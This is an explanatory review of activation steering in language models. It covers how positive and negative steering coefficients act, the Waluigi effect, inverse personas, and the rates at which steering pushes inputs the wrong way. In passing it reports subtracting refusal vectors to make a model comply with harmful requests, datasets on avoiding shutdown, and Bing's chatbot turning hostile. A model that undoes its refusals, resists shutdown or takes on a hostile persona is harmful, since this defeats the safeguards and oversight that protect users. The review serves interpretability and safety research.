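# Positive and negative steering coefficients in language models: how reliable and how symmetric their effects are

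## What does steering a language model mean, and what is an inverse persona?

Steering a language model means changing its behaviour by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal calculations while it writes. Steering doesn't change the prompt or the weights the model learned in training. Researchers multiply the vector by a coefficient, α, before adding it. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign sets the direction. For example, a vector for flattery should make a model more flattering at α = +1, and people often expect something like the reverse at α = −1.

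Older ways to adapt a model include fine-tuning, which continues the training and changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little compute to run. Steering is also scientifically interesting because, if adding one direction strengthens a trait and subtracting it has the opposite effect, the direction may reveal something about how the model represents that trait.

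### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the description that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector that it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

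vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is called the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so only the differences between logits matter. If there were only two candidate tokens, equal logits would give each a probability of 50%, while a difference of 2 would give about 88% and 12%. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

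Since every component contributes by addition, a researcher can add a vector at layer 13, for example, and it will reach the later layers just as another component's output would. Steering rests on the hypothesis that a trait corresponds to a direction in this space. Braun cites earlier work that found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment.

### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method that much later work follows, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They tested it in Llama 2 Chat, a conversational model from Meta, on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction from developers).

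The method uses multiple-choice questions. One example is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Answer A is yes, which counts as corrigible, and answer B is no. The researchers make two copies of the question, one ending in "A" and the other in "B", and run both through the model. For each copy, they record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. Then they subtract the B recording from the A recording.

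The two texts are identical up to the final letter, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share, such as topic and wording. What remains is the trait, mixed with the plain difference between an A and a B. To keep the letters from dominating, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomise which letter stands for the trait. Averaging over many pairs reduces the remaining noise. With N questions, and with a for the recorded activations, the steering vector is

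v = (1/N) × the sum over all questions of [a(question, trait answer) − a(question, other answer)]

An earlier method, from Turner and colleagues, took the difference from a single pair of prompts. CAA uses hundreds of pairs.

To steer the model, the researchers add αv to the residual stream h at a chosen layer as the model generates text, at every token position after the user's prompt. They choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with α at +1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

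A made-up example with two numbers in place of 4,096 shows the arithmetic.

| Question | Activation with trait answer | Activation with other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Average | | | v = (2, 1) |

Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (1, 4). At α = +1 it becomes (3, 5), and at α = −1 it becomes (−1, 3). Suppose also that the rest of the model adds the two numbers, subtracts 5, and uses the result as the trait answer's lead in logits. The unsteered lead is 0, so the trait answer has a probability of 50%. At α = +1 the lead is 3 and the probability is about 95%. At α = −1 the lead is −3 and the probability is about 5%.

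Positive and negative coefficients have perfectly symmetric effects in this example because it treats the rest of the model as linear. In a real model, the layers after the steered one are not linear, so the method does not guarantee this symmetry.

Swapping the labels, so that the "other" answers counted as the trait, would produce exactly −v. The direction of −v therefore depends on what researchers use as negative examples, which varies between methods. In CAA, the negative example is the contrary answer to the question. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, use free text instead. They give the model pairs of standing instructions, one eliciting a trait and the other suppressing it, and subtract the average activations of the two sets of replies. Their negative examples are therefore replies with the trait suppressed, which need not show an opposite trait.

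### Scoring a trait

One of the two main ways researchers measure the effect of steering is to ask multiple-choice questions and read the logits of the two answer letters. Tan and colleagues define the model's propensity on one input as the logit of the trait answer minus the logit of the other answer, and steerability as the slope of propensity against α. Panickssery and colleagues report the probability of the trait answer instead. Propensity and probability always rank results in the same order, but equal increases in propensity do not produce equal increases in probability. As propensity goes from 0 to 2, the probability rises from 50% to 88%, but as propensity goes from 2 to 4, the probability rises only to 98%.

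For free text, researchers usually ask a second language model to act as judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour replies displayed from 1 to 10, and Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate it from 0 to 100. The wording of the scale matters a good deal for negative coefficients. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes the trait "evil" to the judge as a wish to harm, manipulate or cause suffering, and defines 0 as the trait not being present at all. A warm, generous reply and a dull reply about train times both score 0, so researchers can't use this scale to tell whether a negative coefficient made the model kind or only removed the evil.

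The multiple-choice score can go past neutral, since a negative propensity means that the model favours the other answer. But this is only a preference for one letter over another, on a question that someone wrote with this contrast in mind.

### The Waluigi effect

Negative coefficients have drawn interest not only as a means of control but also because of the Waluigi effect. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite property. The name comes from Waluigi, Luigi's rival in Nintendo's video games. Nardo calls the wanted character the luigi and its opposite the waluigi.

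The argument treats a language model as able to play many characters, called personas. A model that predicts text from the internet has to predict how all sorts of people talk, real and fictional. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the later stages of training as eliciting and refining one of these characters, the helpful Assistant.

In Nardo's example, a character named Bob declares in the prompt that he hates croissants. Bob may really hate them, or he may like them and be hiding it, and a model that predicts text has to allow for both.

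Nardo gives three explanations for the effect and treats them as versions of the same one. One is that people write rules down where other people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is a sign that somebody will discuss them. Another is that stories that introduce a hero tend to introduce an antagonist with the opposite traits.

The remaining explanation is the most relevant to steering. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a signed number. ChatGPT's list might include polite +0.8, politically liberal +0.4, racist −0.7, smart +0.3 and deceitful −0.2. Almost all the information in such a list specifies what politeness or deceit is, and a sign takes perhaps a single bit. Once training has located the wanted character (the luigi), only the signs need to change to specify the opposite character (the waluigi). Nardo expresses this using Kolmogorov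 complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. K(waluigi | luigi), the extra length needed for the waluigi when the luigi is already known, is much smaller than K(waluigi).

However, a short description does not guarantee that a character is likely. A trained model could be able to represent the reversed list compactly and still almost never produce it. Nardo partly anticipates this and suggests that the relevant quantity is probably the character's improbability under the model, not its description length. That seems right, but it means that an argument about information can't settle the question without evidence of what models do.

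Nardo also conjectured that a model will eventually become the waluigi permanently in a long conversation, because a waluigi can imitate a luigi but a luigi never behaves like a waluigi. The conclusion does not follow from the argument as stated. Suppose the luigi always answers "A", the waluigi answers "A" or "B" with equal chance, and both are equally likely at the start. Each "A" doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so the chance of seeing a "B" never rises above 50%, however long the conversation gets.

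The conjecture rests mainly on observations of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned hostile in some conversations and, by Nardo's account, never returned to its earlier behavior. Even so, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the effect as established and offers a formal mechanism for it, in which the model is a combination of several personas.

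A steering vector that works at both signs seems to demonstrate the sign-change argument. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prompt from a user who thinks everyone should eat only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at α = +2, the model called this a great idea. With only the sign changed, to α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and explained why. If a trait and its opposite lie on one line through the model's activations, then finding the trait also finds its opposite, and a character with the opposite traits might be just as easy to reach. But this is far from establishing Nardo's claim, because steering changes the activations directly, while users and trainers have to reach that character through prompts and weight updates.

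### Three meanings of "opposite"

The step also depends on what "opposite" means, and researchers use the word and its relatives for quite different results.

The least demanding is suppression, where the model shows less of the trait and nothing replaces it. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a "persona negation" theorem, which states that, under the paper's assumptions, a negative multiple of one trait's vector can suppress that trait while an unrelated trait remains. The dessert reply at α = −2 seems to be an example of suppression too. It opens with sympathy for the user's enthusiasm and then gives ordinary dietary advice, which is much the same as what an assistant that doesn't flatter would write.

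The contrary trait is more than the absence of the original trait. For sycophancy, it might be contrarianism, meaning disagreement with users even when they are right. Feng and colleagues maintain this distinction by building a separate vector for each end of five personality dimensions, such as "outgoing" and "solitary". When they applied the outgoing vector at α = −1, the judge's score for outgoingness fell from 45.4 to 23.2. Replies with that score could be withdrawn or just neutral, and only a score for solitariness would show which. The vectors for opposing ends point in strongly but not exactly opposite directions, which gives some reason to expect the contrary trait from a minus sign.

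An inverse persona is a coherent character with the opposite traits, recognisable across many situations. *Persona Cartography* (2026) treats a persona as a position in a space of five personality traits, which would make the inverse persona the position reflected through the centre. Specifying such a character takes more than reversing one sign. In *CounterPersona* (2026), which is about protecting people from having their manner copied from their messages, a language model infers a person's tendencies on 16 dimensions of personality and communication style and reverses every one. It also describes the behaviour that goes with each reversal, because the directions alone are too abstract to generate messages from.

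Nardo's own waluigi does not fit the reflected list very well. Reversing every sign in the ChatGPT example gives a character who is rude, rather dim, racist and somewhat deceitful, presumably openly. The secret croissant lover is polite and pretends to hate croissants until it suits him to stop. Nardo describes him as a rebel more than an evil twin. Subtracting a vector for hating croissants might produce open enthusiasm for them, but it is hard to see why it would produce the pretence.

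There may also be no single character opposite a given persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models playing 275 roles and computed the direction from the average role to the default Assistant. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to fully adopt other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical way of speaking. The roles at that end of the axis include bards, ghosts, hermits and tricksters, which differ from the Assistant in many ways but are not its opposite.

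## How are the effects of positive and negative coefficients measured?

To test whether a negative coefficient reverses a vector's effect on a trait, researchers need the model's scores on the same input at positive coefficients, at negative coefficients and without steering. They often reduce those scores to the slope of a fitted line. The slope indicates whether the vector shifts the trait in the intended direction overall, but not whether positive and negative coefficients have equally strong effects. It can be positive even when a negative coefficient strengthens the trait.

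### The propensity curve and its slope

Let m(x, α) be the model's propensity on input x at coefficient α, so that m(x, 0) is the unsteered score. Tan and colleagues compute m(x, α) at seven coefficients: −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The propensity curve plots these scores against α, and steerability is the slope of its best-fit straight line. They fit this line to the curves of single inputs and to the average curve of a whole dataset.

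They use logits rather than probabilities because logits are likely to respond more linearly to changes in activations. Looking at only two logits seems reasonable here, since they found that the two answer tokens consistently had the highest logits. They also tried other ranges of coefficients, and the overall pattern of steerability was similar.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) applies the measure to six newer models and 38 datasets.

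The best-fitting line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Leaving out x for brevity, its slope is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ)(m(α) − m̄) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ and m̄ are the averages over the tested coefficients. When the coefficients are symmetric around zero, ᾱ is 0. The term with m̄ disappears too, because it multiplies the sum of the coefficients, which is also 0. That leaves

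slope = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

For the seven coefficients, Σ α² is 7. Grouping each positive coefficient with its negative counterpart gives

slope = (1.5 × [m(1.5) − m(−1.5)] + 1 × [m(1) − m(−1)] + 0.5 × [m(0.5) − m(−0.5)]) / 7

The slope depends only on the differences between scores at matching positive and negative coefficients, so any amount that steering adds equally at +α and −α cancels. The unsteered score m(0) has a weight of zero, so the slope doesn't separate the positive side's contribution from the negative side's. The largest coefficients have the most influence. If the curve is a straight line, the pair at ±1.5 supplies about 64% of the slope.

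Averaging over a dataset can also hide differences between inputs. The slope of the dataset's average curve equals the average of its inputs' slopes, so a dataset slope of 1 could mean that every input has a slope of 1, or that half have a slope of 3 and the other half −1.

### Odd and even parts

Suppose the propensity is 0.5 at α = −1, 1 without steering and 3 at α = +1. The positive coefficient raises the propensity by 2 and the negative coefficient lowers it by 0.5. The slope, (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25, is the average of these two changes, so it doesn't show that they differ.

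Splitting the effect into two parts makes the imbalance visible. The odd part changes sign when α does, and the even part stays the same:

odd part = [m(α) − m(−α)] / 2

even part = [m(α) + m(−α)] / 2 − m(0)

In the example, the odd part is 1.25 and the even part is 1.75 − 1 = 0.75. The change at +1 is their sum, 2.0, and the change at −1 is the even part minus the odd part, −0.5. The slope equals the odd part and does not include the even part.

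The table compares this example with two other made-up responses that have the same slope.

| Response | m(−1) | m(0) | m(1) | Slope | Change at −1 | Change at +1 | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effects | −0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | +1.25 | 0 |
| Weak negative side | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | −0.5 | +2.0 | 0.75 |
| Trait rises at both signs | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.25 | +1.0 | +3.5 | 2.25 |

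In the last row, both positive and negative coefficients strengthen the trait. This happens whenever the even part is positive and larger in magnitude than the odd part. Someone who saw only the slope would wrongly conclude that subtracting the vector weakens the trait.

Researchers who report steerability could also report the even part without running new experiments, because the seven scores on a propensity curve already include three pairs at opposite coefficients and an unsteered score.

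However, the size of the even part depends on the scale. In the first row, the effects are equal in logits, but the probability of the trait answer is 44% with the negative coefficient, 73% without steering and 90% with the positive coefficient. On that scale, the negative coefficient looks stronger, since it lowers the probability by 29 percentage points and the positive one raises it by 17. A judge's rating from 0 to 100 can distort the comparison even more, since a model that scores 2 for "evil" without steering can lose at most 2 points. Claims that one sign is stronger therefore need to name the scale. It is safer to report whether a single input moved up or down, because the direction is always the same in propensity and probability.

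### Why small coefficients reverse almost any score

If the score responds smoothly to α, a Taylor expansion describes it near zero:

m(α) = m(0) + aα + bα² + smaller terms

Here a is the slope of the curve at α = 0. The change is aα + bα² at a positive coefficient and −aα + bα² at the matching negative one. As α shrinks, α² shrinks faster, so unless a is zero, the aα term eventually becomes larger in magnitude than bα². A small enough coefficient will therefore raise the score at one sign and lower it at the other.

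The last row of the table fits the curve 1 + 1.25α + 2.25α². At ±1, both signs strengthen the trait. At ±0.5, the positive coefficient raises the score by about 1.19 and the negative one lowers it by about 0.06. A researcher who tested only ±0.5 would report that flipping the sign weakly reversed the effect. On this curve, a negative coefficient no longer lowers the score once its magnitude exceeds 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56.

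This argument applies whatever the vector represents. The number a is the dot product of the vector with the gradient of the score, which is the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about ±1/64 with the gradient, and almost never exactly zero. A vector for interest in music, or even a vector of random numbers, would therefore raise a sycophancy score with one sign of the coefficient and lower it with the other.

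Tan and colleagues also note that most evidence for the hypothesis that traits are directions comes from inputs like those used to build the vector, so it shows only local linearity. Any well-behaved function is nearly linear over a small enough region, but the hypothesis requires linearity across the whole space.

This simple approximation may work at coefficients that people would use in practice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicts how strongly 14 related directions will steer a model when each is applied as strongly as a fixed limit on side effects allows. This first-order prediction multiplies the strength of the push by the direction's cosine similarity to the difference-of-means vector, the kind of vector CAA produces. In six cases, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, although the predictions for the Gemma model were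 consistently too low.

A reversal at one modest coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a model represents a trait and its opposite on one line. The evidence would be stronger if the effect were much larger than that of matched random vectors and kept its direction across many inputs and at larger coefficients.

### Three failures that need separate measurements

Steering can fail by shifting the model's behavior on an input in the wrong direction, by having little effect at negative coefficients, or by making the text incoherent. People sometimes call all three "unreliable", but they show up differently in measurements.

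On an anti-steerable input, a positive coefficient moves the model away from the trait. Detecting this requires a score for each input, because the average score can rise even when the scores for many inputs fall.

When the negative side is weak, each sign moves the score in its intended direction, but subtracting the vector changes the score less than adding it does. The evidence for this is the even part of the response, or simply the two changes from the unsteered score, measured on a stated scale.

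Broken output is text that no longer answers the prompt. Propensity is a poor measure of broken output because a model can favour one answer letter while being unable to write a sensible paragraph. For example, in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), a coefficient of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference but often left the model's text incoherent or off-topic.

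Damage to the model's general performance is also largely an even effect, so comparing the two signs would miss it. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) measure this damage by the increase in cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. They prove that in a simplified and perfectly trained model, the increase is proportional to α² for small α, because such a model already predicts its training text as well as possible and a push in either direction can only make it worse. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text and found the same U-shaped curve around zero in the real models they tested. A line fitted to a symmetric U has a slope of zero, which would wrongly suggest that steering does no damage.

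Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as α grows without limit, a transformer's logits approach values that depend on the steering vector and its sign but no longer on the prompt. This happens because the normalisation step before the final matrix rescales the residual stream, which makes everything except an enormous steering vector negligible. Llama models use a form of normalisation in which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so the limiting propensities for positive and negative coefficients are exact opposites, such as +6 and −6. On a multiple-choice test, this would look like perfect control in both directions, even though the question no longer affects the model's answers.

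For this reason, some researchers score coherence separately. *Steering at the Source* scores it for both positive and negative coefficients, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scores the trait, coherence and relevance at coefficients from 1 to 20. Bhattarai and Alhanai say they did not test the fluency of free text, so a vector with a high slope in their results might still make text less fluent.

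In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) measure the effects of refusal vectors with a score that requires readable text. They add the vector on harmless requests and look for a refusal, and subtract it on harmful requests and look for compliance. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of the tested coefficients produces a non-degenerate reply of the wanted kind. They exclude prompts where the unsteered model already gives such a reply. Their steerability score is the average of the success rates at the two signs. They separately report how many prompts get a degenerate reply at one or more coefficients.

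This score has advantages over a slope because both signs have a definite behaviour to reach and gibberish gets no credit. But a score of 0.75 could mean 75% success at each sign, or 100% at one and 50% at the other. Because any coefficient that works counts, a vector that needs a coefficient of 2 on one side and −11 on the other could also score perfectly. Bodin and colleagues also report the median of the smallest coefficients that work, which is more informative about strength. However, they test the two signs on different kinds of request, so the median doesn't show how unequal the effects are on the same input.

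### What counts as anti-steering

Researchers also disagree about when an input has moved the wrong way. Tan and colleagues call an input anti-steerable if the slope of its own propensity curve is negative. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls an input anti-steerable if its steered score, mostly at α = 1, is lower than its unsteered score. Braun uses the same test in his thesis and also reports the slope of the average curve. A different rule uses only the steered score, and counts an input as having moved the wrong way if that score is below zero, meaning that the steered model favours the other answer.

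These definitions can disagree in every direction, as four made-up inputs show.

| Input | m(−1) | m(0) | m(1) | Negative slope? | Negative shift at α = 1? | Steered score below zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | −1 | No | No | Yes |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | No |

Input A's score moves as intended at both signs but starts too low to cross zero. Input B's score moves in the wrong direction at both signs, but the model still favours the trait. Steering weakens the trait at either sign on input C and strengthens it at either sign on input D. For C and D, the direction of the slope depends only on which sign has the larger effect.

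The shift from the unsteered score most closely matches the ordinary meaning of steering an input the wrong way, but a test at α = 1 doesn't show what happens at α = −1. The slope uses both signs but can mislead when the score doesn't change linearly with the coefficient. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, trait expression rose at small coefficients, peaked and then fell, and the trend over the full range was negative for most personas. The slope definition counts the vectors for those personas as steering the wrong way, although they increased the trait at small coefficients.

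*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* uses "anti-steerable" in yet another sense, for the roughly one-quarter of prompts whose logit difference barely moves unless the coefficient is extreme. This figure is not comparable with the others, because a logit difference that barely moves is different from one that moves the wrong way.

The definition matters most for *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), which defines Δ as the probability of a target token minus that of an anti-target token, at the first position the steered model generates. Its anti-steer rate is the share of inputs with Δ below zero, averaged over ten positive coefficients from 0.25 to 5. The paper calls Δ a "probability shift", but the printed formula does not subtract the unsteered score. Any input whose steered score is below zero therefore counts as anti-steered,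 including one like A.

Their result for random vectors shows why this is a problem. These vectors "anti-steer" 60–86% of the time in most conditions. If the rate measured a shift from the unsteered score, it should be near 50% for small coefficients, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other. Under the printed formula, the rate could exceed 50% even if steering never moved the score the wrong way, because the unsteered model may already prefer the anti-target token on most inputs and a random vector may seldom change that.

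The numbers are not enough to confirm this explanation, because coefficients as high as 5 could have a large even effect, with random pushes in either direction lowering the target token's probability. Subtracting the unsteered score for each input would distinguish between the two possibilities. Without that step, Azizi and colleagues' anti-steer rates are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues or Braun and colleagues, and may partly reflect which outputs were already more likely before steering.

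## How often does steering push an input the wrong way?

In multiple-choice tests, steering vectors built by contrastive activation addition move between about one sixth and one half of inputs away from the trait they are meant to strengthen, depending on the model. The share in a single dataset can be as low as 3% or as high as 50%. Most vectors still strengthen the trait on average. The best counts come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. The few results on newer models and on open-ended answers are, if anything, less encouraging.

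### The first study of individual inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse how steerability varies between inputs. Most of their 40 datasets come from a public collection of questions that a language model wrote to test other models. A typical question asks whether the model would make a particular statement, such as that the speaker achieves more by working in secret. The questions cover traits such as an interest in music, a belief in Hinduism and a wish to avoid being shut down.

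They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and the remaining 50% to test. A dataset of 1,000 questions therefore gives slopes for 500 inputs not used to build the vector. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, adding the vector only at the last token position.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. In a dataset about whether the model would accept a new goal that is no more or less dangerous than its old one, most slopes lay around a single high value, but the spread was still large. Datasets with a low median slope more often had two separate clusters, as in a dataset about preferring short-term rewards to long-term ones. In some of these datasets, one whole cluster lay below zero, so the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on a distinct group of questions. In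 several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Random vectors would push half of inputs the wrong way on average. A share near 50% on the worst datasets therefore suggests that the vector has little consistent relation to the trait, in which case neither sign of the coefficient would give reliable control. A vector that consistently pointed the wrong way would move nearly all inputs away from the trait, and changing its sign would fix it.

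Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers for the worst datasets and found that the best layer was the same for almost all of them, so steering at the wrong layer probably doesn't explain the poor results. They suggest instead that the datasets may be too small or poor in quality, that the model may not represent the trait as a direction, or that what people regard as one trait may be several separate behaviours in the model.

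### A bias towards certain answers

Part of the variation comes from which answer option represents the trait. The trait answer is option A in some questions and option B in others, and in the persona datasets it is also sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Tan and colleagues found that the average slope differed a great deal between these groups. The model was easier to steer when the trait answer was B in the dataset about accepting a new goal, but when it was A in a dataset about whether the model knows that it is a language model. Across datasets, there was a general tendency towards "Yes" but no consistent preference for either letter.

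Tan and colleagues balanced the training data to keep the answer letters out of the vector, but the later layers may still respond to the vector differently depending on which letter stands for the trait.

Suppose each unit of α raises the trait answer's lead by 0.5 logits, as intended, but also raises A by 1.5 logits relative to B. The slope is then 2 when the trait answer is A, because the two effects add, and −1 when it is B, because they oppose each other. If the trait answer is A for half of the inputs and B for the other half, the dataset will have two clusters, half of its inputs will be anti-steerable, and its average slope will be 0.5.

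Tan and colleagues call this a steerability bias and distinguish it from the familiar tendency of language models to favour one option regardless of the question. Subtracting a constant from the score can correct that tendency, but it doesn't correct steerability bias because it shifts the propensity curve up or down without changing its slope.

In the example above, the average slope still correctly measures the vector's effect on the trait, because the letters balance out in the test set, but the bias adds reversals. This suggests that some of the anti-steerable inputs in these studies result from the multiple-choice format, and that the same vector might reverse less often in free text, which has no answer letters. The format is unlikely to explain all of them, though. Answer position and wording accounted for a large part of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained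 unexplained.

### Does the problem carry over between models and prompts?

Traits that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in others, which suggests that reversals aren't a quirk of one model. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by average slope in each of their two models and found a rank correlation of 0.769, where 1 would mean identical order. Rankings for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b also agreed closely with these. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, which seems fair for averages, but the correlation doesn't show whether the same questions reverse in both models. The amount of variation within a dataset correlated less between the two models (0.465), so reliability may depend on the model more than the average effect does.

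They also tested whether a vector built under one prompt still works under another. They changed the prompt by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as telling the model that it is, or is not, being watched by humans. They put this sentence in either the user's message or the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The correlation between a dataset's slope under the original prompt and its slope under the changed prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Traits that are easy to steer under the original prompt therefore tend to be easy to steer under the changed ones, but the slopes were lower on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

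The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The correlation between the gap in unsteered behaviour and how well the vector transferred was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This matters because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. An inverse persona is an extreme case, since it would differ from the model's normal behaviour in many ways.

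### Seven ways to build the vector

Braun and colleagues tested whether better prompts would produce a more reliable vector, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. They compared seven types of prompt, each containing at least one of three elements: the filled-in answer letter that CAA normally uses, an instruction that encourages or discourages the trait, and five worked examples. For each prompt type and dataset, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, which were always in the same plain format.

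All seven prompt types raised the average propensity, and none was clearly better than the rest. But at α = 1, 29–43% of all test inputs moved away from the trait, depending on the prompt type. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. In the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half of the inputs moved the wrong way, and some prompt types lowered the average propensity.

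The seven vectors for a given dataset often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Surprisingly, they still performed similarly. This suggests that the wording of the training prompts isn't the main obstacle, which fits with Tan and colleagues' finding that the dataset matters most.

Azizi and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues found 30–50% of inputs were steered the wrong way. That range is misleading as a general description of CAA, because the best datasets in Braun and colleagues' study have almost no reversals. Anyone who wants to steer a particular trait should measure the share of reversed inputs for that trait.

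The table shows two made-up inputs, P with a slope of +3 and Q with a slope of −1. Their average slope is +1, even though steering pushes Q the wrong way.

| Coefficient | Propensity on P | Propensity on Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

On input Q, the positive coefficient lowers the probability of the trait answer from 73% to 50%, and the negative coefficient raises it to 88%. A plot of the average would still look as if steering controlled the trait in both directions. If a dataset contained only inputs like P and Q, the average slope would stay positive until three-quarters of the inputs were like Q.

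If an input responds roughly linearly and moves the wrong way at a positive coefficient, it also moves the wrong way at a negative one. Subtracting a sycophancy vector to make a model less sycophantic may therefore make it more sycophantic on a substantial minority of questions. These wrong-way responses also make the average effect a poor guide to whether an inverse persona has appeared, because such a persona would have to show the opposite traits in most situations.

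The shares of anti-steerable inputs count every reversal equally, whether an input's propensity falls by 0.01 or by 3. A fall of 0.01 would hardly matter in practice, so it would be more useful to report the share of inputs that move the wrong way by more than a stated amount, or the share on which the model's chosen answer changes.

### Other methods and newer models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison across models. It tests three methods, not including CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

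One of the methods, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the model's prediction at the last layer with the one an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. Its inventors had reported results only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Accuracy at picking the single correct answer rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. The largest gain was from 26% to 32%, in the original Llama 7B, and the largest loss was from 44% to 39%, in Qwen 2 72B.

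The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. A task vector is a whole activation recorded from such a prompt, and it replaces the model's activation at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues measured how often each method reached at least 90% of the model's accuracy with five worked examples. With the original settings, function vectors did so in 20% of the combinations of model and task, and an extensive search for better settings raised this to 52%. Task vectors did so in 35%.

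None of these figures measures how often steering pushes an input the wrong way, since a method can fail without doing that. They do show that success on one or two models is weak evidence about others. This is slightly at odds with Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the dataset matters more than the model. The methods are different enough that both could be right, but Tan and colleagues compared far fewer models.

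In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) provide the most direct evidence on a newer model. They applied CAA to 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets, using the same slope measure and seven coefficients. For each trait, they steered at the layer with the highest average slope. They also trained a small network to predict the best layer for each input, and tested it on held-out questions.

They also measured open-ended answers, using pairs of ready-made answers to a question, one truthful and one false, or one safe and one unsafe. They added up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and scored the model by how much higher the total was for the truthful or safe answer. The table gives the share of inputs without a positive slope, calculated from the reported shares with a positive slope.

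| Model | Multiple choice, one layer per trait | Multiple choice, layer chosen per input | Truthful answers, one layer | Safe answers, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.6% | 15.4% | 36.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 16.7% | 14.6% | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.6% | 21.8% | 48.4% | 47.2% |

The share for Llama 2 is lower than the 29–43% that Braun and colleagues reported. This may be because the studies used different datasets and Gadgil and colleagues chose the layer separately for each trait.

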